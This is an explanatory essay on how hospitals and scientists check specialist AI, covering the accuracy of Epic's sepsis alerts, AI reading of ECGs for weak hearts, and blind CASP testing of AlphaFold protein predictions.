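No single test can settle whether a sepsis alert was right. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites an official American estimate that one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis. Early treatment helps, but the early signs, such as a fast pulse, fever and confusion, have many other causes.

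A sepsis alert system calculates a risk score, typically every 15 minutes, from data in a patient's electronic record, such as age, pulse, blood results and medicines. If the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, the system alerts a doctor or nurse, who may then examine the patient, send blood to the laboratory and start antibiotics.

### What routine use did not expose

Epic Systems, whose record software runs in more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

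Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They measured an area under the curve of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. In 660 of those 843, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway. An alert might have helped in the other 183, or about one in every 38 stays flagged.

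Staff could see the false alarms, but they expect some from any cautious warning system. The misses, like missed polyps, were harder to notice. Many of the correct alerts were also less useful than they looked. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment, producing a correct alert that came too late to help.

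The Michigan team therefore left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Kamran and colleagues later found that the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before treatment.

Epic disputed the Michigan results, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Researchers at another hospital, who identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, measured 0.83 for the same model. But most of the evidence is closer to Michigan's figure. TechTarget reports that a review of outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools put the sepsis model's average at 0.65.

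Like the auditors of the spending-based algorithm, the Michigan researchers had to choose the right outcome to check the model against. To see why Epic's labels were a poor reference standard, they had to know how doctors recognise, treat and bill for sepsis.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. Three evaluations appeared in 2026: *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues), *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues), and the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues).

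| | Wong and colleagues (2026) | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits and stays | 227,091 in four health systems | 198,494 in nine hospitals | 31,951 in three hospitals |
| Retrained on local patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff received alerts | Yes | No | No |
| Area under the curve | 0.82–0.92, by health system | 0.85–0.94, by definition of sepsis | 0.86 |
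| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13–26% | 6–11% | 14.5% |

The values in the last row depend on where each team set the alert threshold, so they can't be used to rank the hospitals. Wong's 2026 team ran the old model silently in the background on the same patients as the new one, and the new model outperformed it at every site and every threshold. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old model in August 2025.

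The averages leave out some patients. Epic advises against relying on the new model in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that window, and the researchers excluded them. A threshold that caught 60% of the rest would catch only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The result also depends on whether the model is scored once per hospital stay or every hour. Tuttle and colleagues first scored each stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave the area under the curve of 0.86 in the table. They then checked, for each hour of the stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The area under the curve dropped to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

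### Doctors' judgement in the label

To monitor its sepsis model, a hospital needs to know which patients had sepsis. Researchers often use a definition called Sepsis-3. In their studies, a patient meets it if a doctor orders a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics at about the same time as the patient's organs begin to fail. If no doctor suspects an infection, nobody places these orders and the patient does not count as a case.

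Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same patients. Sepsis-3 produced 5,832 cases, the definition used in American hospital quality reports produced 2,366, and the one used for national disease surveillance produced 3,881. The model separated cases from other patients best under the quality-reporting definition, but its alerts were most often right under Sepsis-3. A hospital could therefore make the same model look better or worse by choosing a different definition.

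A label that depends on doctors also becomes less reliable as doctors lose skill. In an invented example, 100 patients have sepsis and the AI flags 60 of them. Doctors recognise nearly all the flagged patients, but after years of relying on alerts they recognise fewer of the other 40.

| | Before the loss of skill | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients whom doctors recognise | 55 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
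| Unflagged patients whom doctors recognise | 25 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Cases in the records | 80 | 65 |
| AI's apparent sensitivity | 55/80 = 69% | 55/65 = 85% |
| AI's true sensitivity | 60% | 60% |

The share of the AI's misses that doctors catch has fallen from 63% to 25%, yet the AI appears to have improved because patients whom both missed are recorded as correct negatives. Nobody has shown this happening in a real hospital, but it follows from any definition of the disease that requires a doctor to suspect it. Monitoring based on such outcomes is a poor safeguard against deskilling because it depends on the diagnostic skill that doctors are losing.

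### Treatment that removes or creates cases

Sepsis alerts are supposed to change what happens to patients, but when they lead to successful treatment, the AI looks less accurate because the prevented cases are counted as false alarms. Suppose an AI flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without extra treatment, and misses another ten who develop it. If prompt antibiotics prevent sepsis in 20 of the 40, the records will show 20 correct alerts instead of 40, and the AI's apparent sensitivity will be 67% (20 of 30) instead of 80% (40 of 50).

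Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in a 2026 preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, although the model's accuracy had not changed. A hospital that trusted the measured figures might switch off a model that was saving lives.

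Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A doctor who gets an alert may order a culture and antibiotics just in case, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. If the patient's kidneys are failing for some other reason, a false alarm can then be recorded as a case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which is reassuring, although the old model had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals.

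Some predictions help cause the outcomes they predict. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients who a model predicts will do badly, some of those patients will do badly because they didn't get it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that such a model can harm patients and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well.

Dutta's and Tuttle's teams avoided these problems by hiding the scores from staff. The best time to measure a model is while its scores are hidden, but that period ends when the hospital switches the alerts on.

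### Patients nobody tests

Doctors look harder for disease in patients an AI has flagged. Statisticians have studied the resulting error, verification bias, since at least the 1980s. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The AI flags 70 of them, along with 80 healthy people. Doctors test everyone it flags and a random fifth of the rest, so they find all 70 flagged cases but only six of the 30 that the AI missed. The AI's sensitivity appears to be 70 out of 76, or 92%, when it is really 70%.

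The hospital could correct the figure by multiplying the six by five, but only because the fifth was chosen at random. In practice, doctors test the unflagged patients who look ill, so simple multiplication would give the wrong answer.

The bias is probably smaller for sepsis than for slower diseases. A patient with untreated sepsis usually gets visibly worse within hours or days, whereas a tumour that an AI missed on a chest X-ray can go unnoticed for a year or more.

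### Faults in a small group

An AI can also get worse for one kind of patient while its average barely moves. The hospital then needs far more cases to notice. Suppose an AI normally catches 90% of cases, and the hospital wants to know if that falls to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If the 90% baseline is known exactly, the standard formula gives

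*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 253 confirmed cases.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If 6 in 1,000 people have the disease, the hospital has to follow about 42,000 people to get 253 cases.

Now suppose the fault affects only a group that makes up 5% of those people and has the disease as often as everyone else.

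| How the hospital looks for the fault | Confirmed cases needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fault affects everyone | 253 | About 42,000 |
| Fault affects the 5% group, tracked separately | 253 from that group | About 840,000 |
| Fault affects the 5% group, but only the overall average is tracked | About 90,000 | About 15 million |

The number in the last row is so large because a five-point fall in sensitivity in 5% of cases lowers overall sensitivity by only a quarter of a point.

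Sepsis is more common than the disease in this example, but the same problem arises. In Tuttle's data, the model caught 62% of all cases but only 35% of those in patients under 34, who accounted for 54 of the 1,049 cases. Leaving them out would raise overall sensitivity by little more than one point. At the rate these hospitals recorded cases, they could detect a five-point fall in overall sensitivity in about six weeks. Detecting the same fall among patients under 34 would take more than two years.

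The low figure for young patients may be due to the shared threshold of 25 rather than poorer predictions. The model ranked them by risk about as accurately as it did everyone else, but gave them lower scores, so fewer reached the threshold. A lower threshold for young patients might solve much of the problem, but it would also cause more false alarms.

A hospital also has to guess which groups of patients to monitor. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that monitoring by group works well only if the chosen groups overlap with the patients for whom the model is failing. Monitoring every possible group would cause too many false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Choosing a few sensible groups requires someone who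 knows, for example, that patients on drugs that suppress the immune system may have sepsis without a fever.

### Experts who confirm the cases

Outcome-based monitoring reduces the number of experts needed to check alerts one by one, but someone still has to define a case and confirm which patients meet the definition. Wong and colleagues (2026) describe manual review by physicians as the standard for judging automated definitions. Dutta and colleagues checked their code and definitions against 35 patient records. That is enough to catch a gross mistake, but the true error rate could still be about 8% even if the check found no errors.

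As with the cleared chest films, the experts would also have to review a sample of patients the AI did not flag. In the 2021 Michigan data, about 5% of unflagged stays involved sepsis, so reviewing 1,000 of them at random would find about 54 missed cases. For the rarer disease in the sample-size example, with an AI that catches 90% of cases, 1,000 reviews would find fewer than one missed case on average.

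Reviewing a finished record is easier than diagnosing a patient at the bedside, because the reviewer knows what the laboratory found, how the patient responded to antibiotics and what happened afterwards. A small panel could also serve several hospitals, so an organisation may need far fewer experts for monitoring than for reviewing each alert. But the panel has to recognise sepsis in patients whom neither the AI nor the treating doctors suspected of having it. People mostly learn to do that by treating patients, so a health service that stopped training doctors to recognise sepsis without alerts would eventually run short of reviewers too.

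### Laboratory results, deaths and hidden alerts

Laboratory results can help a hospital check a sepsis AI, but they don't remove the need for expert reviewers. The AI's prediction doesn't affect a laboratory measurement of kidney function, and when an AI predicts a laboratory value directly, the measurement shows whether it was right. Sepsis is harder to confirm because kidneys can fail for many reasons, and a positive culture does not by itself show that an infection is damaging the organs. The results can also be biased if clinicians order more tests for patients the AI flags. A hospital could remove that bias by running a fixed set of tests on randomly chosen patients, but experts would still have to decide which combinations of results count as sepsis.

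Deaths are harder to dispute, but they are a weak signal of an alert's accuracy. Suppose 15% of patients with sepsis die, the AI's sensitivity falls by five percentage points, and each additional miss raises that patient's risk of dying by five percentage points. The death rate would rise from 15% to 15.25%. Detecting that rise would take about 127,000 cases of sepsis, or about 25 years of cases at the hospitals Tuttle and colleagues studied.

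Many other things also affect the death rate. Ansari and colleagues note that deaths may stay the same because staff ignore a good alert or lack an effective treatment, and may fall because of the season or other changes in care. A before-and-after study of Epic's original model reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after alerts began. Dutta and colleagues treat that result with caution, partly because staff who are watching for sepsis diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no lives are saved.

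When an outcome takes a long time to observe, a hospital can track an earlier one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking how well a 30-day survival model predicts survival at five days. This gives earlier warning of problems, but someone must first show that the early outcome predicts the later one well.

Randomly withholding alerts is a stronger answer. The AI would score every patient, but the hospital would hide the alerts for a random few. The hospital would learn how accurate the scores are when nobody acts on them, and how many of those patients the staff recognise on their own.

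Hiding alerts for some patients still would not establish who had sepsis. A patient whose alert is hidden becomes a recorded case only if a doctor suspects sepsis, so the hospital would need to review records or run a standard set of tests in both groups. Comparing deaths between the groups would show whether the alerts save lives without having to determine who had sepsis, but it would require a very large number of patients.

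Withholding alerts also carries a risk, and Ansari and colleagues question whether it is ethical once alerts are part of normal care. The Polish colonoscopy results are weak evidence that AI was to blame, but they suggest that staff who are used to alerts may be less watchful when one fails to appear. Wong's 2026 team could not run both models silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. The safest time for a trial that withholds alerts is therefore when a hospital first introduces the AI, before anyone relies on it.

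Another option is to correct the results statistically. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back, which recovered the true accuracy in their simulations. Their method needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works. It also assumes that analysts have accounted for everything that influences both who gets treated and who gets sepsis, which no data can prove. And it handles only one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes. Feng and colleagues (2023) tested other corrections in simulations and found that randomising treatment sped up detection of some faults but slowed it for others. All these methods require people who understand both the disease and the statistics.

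### Rules on monitoring after sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as medical devices, but not all of it. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that American law exempts decision-support software that meets certain criteria, such as not analysing medical images. The FDA has authorised at least one sepsis tool as a device. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. This works badly for a missed alert, because somebody first has to realise that the software should have raised one.

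In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on how a maker can get approval in advance for planned updates to an AI device. The maker submits a plan describing the changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, advises companies to include monitoring in these plans. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the guidance is not binding. The FDA also plans to publish final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

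The FDA has not settled how makers or hospitals should measure performance in everyday use. It has asked the public which measures, data and methods to use, and whether human experts should review results, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. In the Stanford policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) urge policymakers to consider requiring AI vendors to monitor their products after deployment. They propose software that signals when confidence in an AI's answer is low. The signal would come long before the outcome is known, but it would miss wrong answers given with high confidence.

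European law imposes a firmer duty to monitor. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which covers software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment, requires makers to actively collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life. They must also report serious incidents and significant increases in less serious ones. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a similar monitoring duty and rules on human oversight for high-risk AI, but these do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

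A maker could collect a lot of data under such rules and still be unable to detect a serious fault. Regulators could ask each maker to state who will confirm the cases, how it will find the cases the AI missed, and how many cases it expects each year in each important group of patients. For a model like the one at Tuttle's hospitals, the answers would show that detecting a five-point fall among young adults would probably take about two years.

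## Heart tracings and protein structures that no human could read

Sepsis alerts are hard to check because no single test shows who had sepsis. A weak heart is easier to confirm, since an ultrasound scan can measure how well it pumps. AI can now detect most weak hearts from an electrocardiogram, which cardiologists have never been able to do reliably. The AI system AlphaFold predicts protein shapes that no biologist could work out by eye. Experts never had these skills to lose, so finding the systems' errors depends instead on the ability to measure the right answer.

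### A weak pump in an ordinary tracing

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signals through electrodes on the skin. It is quick and cheap, and doctors use it mainly to look for abnormal rhythms and signs of a heart attack. They judge how strongly the heart pumps by its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. If the chamber holds 120 ml when full and 50 ml after it contracts, the ejection fraction is 70/120, or 58%, which is normal. If it holds 150 ml when full and 100 ml after it contracts, the fraction is 33% and the heart is weak.

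According to the review *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms for the Clinical Diagnosis of Cardiovascular Diseases*, an ordinary ECG misses many weak hearts and gives many false alarms. Cardiologists do have some clues, such as left bundle branch block, a visible pattern that significantly raises the risk of a weak heart (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026, *Detection and prognostic stratification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction in left bundle branch block*). But when a tracing looks normal and the AI reports no problem, a cardiologist can't tell from the tracing whether the AI is right.

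Developers train the AI on pairs of tests, an ECG and an ultrasound scan from the same patient. The AI uses the ECG tracing to estimate the probability that the heart is weak. A training program compares the estimate with the ultrasound result and adjusts the AI to reduce the error. Over thousands of pairs, the AI learns patterns that nobody had to describe to it.

In the original 2019 study, Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained an AI on 44,959 patients and tested it on 52,870 others. It identified 86% of patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less and correctly ruled out the condition in 86% of the rest. The EAGLE trial, published in 2021, tested whether such results help doctors. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs for Detection of Structural, Metabolic and Systemic Disease*, a 2026 review, describes it as a randomised trial in primary care that gave clinicians AI results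 for patients without known heart failure. Within 90 days, clinicians with the AI had diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for clinicians without it.

The accuracy has held up at other hospitals. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (2026) reports a test on 13,960 patients at four US sites. The AI flagged 84.5% of the patients with weak hearts and correctly cleared 83.6% of the others. Of the patients it flagged, 30.5% had a weak heart, compared with 1.6% of those it cleared.

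### Why cleared patients rarely get a scan

A doctor who doubts the AI's result for one patient can order an ultrasound. A sonographer records the chamber as it fills and empties, then calculates the ejection fraction from its volumes when full and after it empties. Nobody needs to understand how the AI reads the tracing to do this check. Two people measuring the same scan may differ by a few percentage points, so the check is least certain near the cut-off.

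But the hospital uses the AI to avoid scanning everyone, so most of the patients it clears never have this check. Every patient in the validation study had an ultrasound within 30 days of the ECG, but only because a doctor had ordered one as part of ordinary care. People in a screening programme would mostly be healthier. The table applies the study's accuracy to 10,000 people in each setting, assuming that 2% of those screened have a weak heart.

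| Per 10,000 people | Patients like those in the study | People in a screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Have a weak heart | 790 | 200 |
| Weak hearts the AI flags | 668 | 169 |
| Normal hearts the AI flags | 1,510 | 1,607 |
| Weak hearts the AI clears | 122 | 31 |
| Scans of cleared people needed to find one miss | About 64 | About 265 |

A hospital with a waiting list for ultrasound is unlikely to do 265 scans to find one missed case. Even among flagged patients in the EAGLE trial, only about half had a scan within the study period when their clinicians saw the result, compared with 38% when the clinicians did not.

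The value of *c* in the earlier formula for missed cases, *m* × (1 − *c*), now depends mainly on how many of the patients whose weak hearts were missed have an ultrasound for another reason. Training cardiologists to read tracings better would barely raise it. The hospital could estimate *m* by scanning a random sample of cleared patients, as with the cleared chest films. Running the AI on the old tracings of everyone who has had an ultrasound anyway would cost less, but those patients are more likely than others to have symptoms.

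Comparisons like this have already shown researchers where such AI is weaker, even though they could not see a weak heart in any tracing themselves. In intensive care, the AI caught 73% of weak hearts and correctly cleared 78% of patients without one, according to *A Screening Method for Determining Left Ventricular Systolic Function*. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that one Korean model gave more false alarms when the tracing was noisy.

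Ultrasound can't expose every error, because the AI learned from ultrasound results. If the scans at the training hospitals consistently overestimated the ejection fraction in some patients, the AI would learn the same mistake, and similar scans elsewhere would seem to confirm its estimates. Finding the mistake would take a different kind of measurement, such as magnetic resonance imaging.

### Blind tests for protein structures

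A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, usually several hundred, that folds into a shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can act on it. A chain of just 100 amino acids could take more than 10¹⁰⁰ shapes (Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*), so nobody can find the right one by trying them all.

Laboratories measure the shape instead. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and use the scattered rays to map where the electrons are. They then fit the atoms into this map. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the protein and combine images of them. Hill and Stein (2026) say in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that determining one structure takes months to years and costs about $100,000 or more.

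AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure in minutes. It learned from structures that laboratories had measured, and it compares versions of a protein from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A public database now holds more than 200 million of its predictions, while laboratories have measured the structures of about 130,000 different proteins.

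The main outside test is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a competition held every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to finish and keep the results secret. The organisers publish only the amino acid sequences, competitors submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures.

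Before CASP, developers usually tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful researchers could bias their predictions towards the known answer. A blind test prevents this. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that without clear evidence of failure, researchers would have spent years on methods that did not work.

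At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many single proteins about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. Scores have hardly risen since. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) think that for most single proteins, the remaining disagreement between prediction and measurement is no larger than the uncertainty in the experiments. The predictions can now expose small errors in measured structures, and in the 2024 round an assessor used them to suggest possible corrections to three. When a prediction and a measured structure disagree by this little, researchers have to go back to the experimental data to see which fits better.

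### Confident and wrong

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. If these scores have proved reliable, they can show people which parts of the structure to check, although they are not an audit because they come from the AI itself. According to CASP (2026), the accuracy estimates supplied by the builders of protein models have been consistently reliable.

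Even when confidence estimates are reliable, some confident predictions are wrong. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with 215 recent laboratory structures. They measured the distance between the predicted position of each amino acid's central atom and its position in the laboratory structure, in ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

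| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two laboratory structures of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row compares laboratory structures of the same protein in different crystals. These differ partly because proteins bend, so some of the 10% in the first row probably reflects flexibility rather than error. An error of 2 Å may not affect a comparison between distantly related proteins, but it could mislead a chemist trying to fit a drug into a pocket.

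For 102 of the proteins, the researchers also compared the predictions directly with density maps. They looked at side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the main chain and often do the protein's chemical work. The experimental data clearly contradicted 7% of side chains in the parts that AlphaFold had predicted with a confidence of at least 70. The figure for matched pairs of laboratory structures was 2%. The error rate was also 7% among the amino acids that mattered most, those that the original scientists had discussed in their papers. AlphaFold misplaced the side chains of 53 of these 733 amino acids.

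A wrong AlphaFold structure can look like a perfectly good protein, so an expert could not have found these errors by looking for odd shapes. AlphaFold's structures were more regular than the laboratory ones, with 0.2% of side chains in unusual positions compared with 1.5%.

AlphaFold can get the shapes of two sections of a protein right but the angle between them wrong, which puts every atom in one section out of place relative to the other. Terwilliger and colleagues found that distances between nearby atoms were typically off by only 0.1 Å, while those between atoms about 50 Å apart were off by 0.7 Å. Large size was also the main cause of poor scores for single proteins in the 2024 CASP. Of the 21 proteins or parts of proteins for which even the best prediction scored below 90 out of 100, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

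These error rates apply to the kinds of protein that laboratories managed to crystallise. In the sample, 86% of amino acids had a confidence score above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. Many of the low-scoring parts of human proteins probably have no fixed shape, and so no single correct structure to measure.

### Newer models and harder targets

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 at that year's CASP. The larger problem now is predicting complexes, in which several molecules fit together. The best groups predicted slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard, probably because the two proteins did not evolve together, which leaves no shared pattern for the AI to use. Even the most successful group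 did poorly on three of the eight such cases.

AlphaFold 3 beat every competing group at predicting the structures of drug-like molecules bound to proteins, though predictions often fell short of laboratory accuracy. AI was no better than older methods at predicting the structure of RNA, a relative of DNA, and both did badly unless laboratories had already measured a related structure.

Better confidence scores would help users decide which predicted protein complexes to trust. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, turn AlphaFold's scores for the contact between two proteins into probabilities. They take past predictions whose correct structures are known and count how many with a given score were good enough. If 70% were, a new prediction with that score gets a 70% probability of being good enough. Users need this help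 because the AlphaFold database recently gained almost two million high-confidence predictions of complexes, as The Scientist reports in *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*. But the probabilities are only as reliable as the measured structures used to calculate them, and they may mislead for a new kind of complex.

CASP's 2026 round concentrated on these weak areas. Its organisers told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold 3 could predict well was probably too easy to include, so scores from that round will understate AI's accuracy on ordinary proteins. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, say that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including antibody complexes. The report is based on information from the supercomputer centre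 and gives only rankings, so it doesn't show how much accuracy improved.

### Predicting an answer and measuring it

If an AI clears a patient and a sonographer then measures an ejection fraction of 33%, the sonographer has caught an error without seeing anything wrong in the tracing. Similarly, a crystallographer can show that AlphaFold misplaced part of a protein without being able to predict any protein's shape. An audit requires only the skill of measuring the answer, which is different from the skill of predicting it.

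The two skills overlap much more in colonoscopy, where a doctor looking for polyps that the AI missed does the same job as the AI. Relying on the AI could therefore weaken the skill needed to check it. By contrast, a sonographer gets as much practice as before when a colleague uses AI to read ECGs, provided doctors keep ordering scans.

CASP shows that human skill at checking protein structure predictions can stay valuable even after skill at making them loses its value. For much of the competition's history, entries with human input beat fully automatic ones. In 2024 an automatic entry was the most accurate for single proteins. The assessors could still score it because laboratories had measured the actual structures.

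So the first step in the case for alarm, that catching a specialist AI's errors needs independent human skill, is true here only in a weaker form, because the people checking need skill but not at the AI's task. Measuring also takes judgement. In one protein that Terwilliger's team examined, the prediction did not match the density map, but the map was unclear there. The protein may take more than one shape at that point, and the prediction may have shown one of the others. People had to understand crystallography to see that this was not a clear error.

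How often anyone can check a single case depends on how much time and money the measurement takes. A doctor worried about one patient can get an ultrasound, but a biologist can seldom spend a year and $100,000 checking one prediction. Terwilliger and colleagues suggest treating predictions as hypotheses and verifying the details by experiment. A biologist who cares about one contact between two parts of a protein may be able to alter an amino acid there and see whether the protein still works, which is cheaper than measuring the whole structure.

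### Whether laboratories are still measuring

If funders decided that AlphaFold had made laboratory work unnecessary, there could eventually be nobody able to check its predictions. So far this has not happened. Hill and Stein counted the structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, from 2017 to early 2024 and found no slowdown after AlphaFold's predictions became widely available in July 2021. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

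Hill and Stein note that this may partly reflect habit, because senior scientists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. Leading journals kept publishing the structures at a similar rate, which suggests that other scientists still found them useful. But hiring and training decisions take years to affect output, so the count is weak evidence about the next generation of crystallographers.

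Mohnen and Gans found that laboratories changed what they measure after AlphaFold's release. They compared proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts with high confidence with those it predicts less well, before and after the release, and estimate that new deposits rose by 41% for fully covered proteins. The increase came from further work on proteins that laboratories had already measured. First structures of new proteins did not increase, and structures with new kinds of fold became less common. These results are compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total, because effort may have moved from one group of proteins to the other.

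A shift away from unfamiliar proteins would weaken the audit even if the total number of proteins stayed the same, because unfamiliar proteins are the hardest test of an AI that learned from familiar ones. CASP's organisers already say that good targets are harder to obtain now that they want only difficult ones.

Other evidence points the other way. Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian which found that, within narrow classes of protein, researchers moved away from the proteins AlphaFold predicts very well. A blog post by seongokryu, *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, describes an analysis in which AlphaFold users deposited 45–49% more structures than similar scientists who did not use it, and worked on more unusual proteins. But productive laboratories adopt AlphaFold sooner, so AlphaFold may not be the reason they deposit more. The studies don't yet settle whether measurement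 is becoming broader or narrower.

Researchers now also use AlphaFold when they measure protein structures. X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered rays but not their phase (how their waves line up), and researchers need both to make a density map. Most estimate the phase from a starting model, such as the structure of a similar protein. By the end of the period Hill and Stein studied, the starting model was an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the X-ray structures that were solved this way and had no similar measured protein.

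This could make the check less independent, because a starting model can influence the map. Crystallographers guard against this by holding back some of the X-ray data and testing whether the finished structure fits them. Terwilliger's results are also reassuring, because the density maps his team built from AlphaFold predictions and X-ray data still revealed errors in those predictions.

The skill most at risk may be the narrower one of obtaining the phases by experiment, for instance from the way certain heavier atoms scatter X-rays. *AlphaFold two years on*, a 2024 review, reports that AlphaFold models provided a workable starting point for 208 of 215 structures that laboratories had originally solved by experimental phasing. If laboratories need the experimental method for only the other seven, they get little practice at it, and students may never learn it. Nobody seems to have measured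 whether this is happening.

Commercial demand may help to keep laboratories measuring, because the public archive has few examples of proteins bound to drugs and AI developers need more. IRIB News, in *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, relays a report in *Nature* that drug companies improved a model called OpenFold3 by training it on more than 20,000 of their own unpublished structures. According to the same article, OpenBind, a project with British government funding, aims to release thousands of new structures. But developers may not pay for the measurements that would best expose their models' faults, and outsiders can't use structures that companies keep secret.

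Engadget reports in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project as it focuses on Gemini* that Google DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team and moved many of its members to other projects. That may slow improvements to AlphaFold, but it does little harm to the audit, which never depended on the people who built AlphaFold.

No comparable count exists for heart ultrasound. ECG screening should create work for sonographers, since doctors in the EAGLE trial ordered more scans for flagged patients. But a hospital could also use the AI to refuse scans to patients the AI clears. That would save money, but the hospital would lose most of its chances to discover what the AI missed.

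### Predictions years ahead

Some ECG software predicts disease that a patient may not have yet, so a scan today can't show whether the prediction is right. *An Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Early Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) describes two models that analyzed tracings doctors had read as normal, taken one to two years before the patient had an ultrasound. The better model identified 82% of the patients whose ultrasound showed a weak heart and correctly cleared 91% of the rest.

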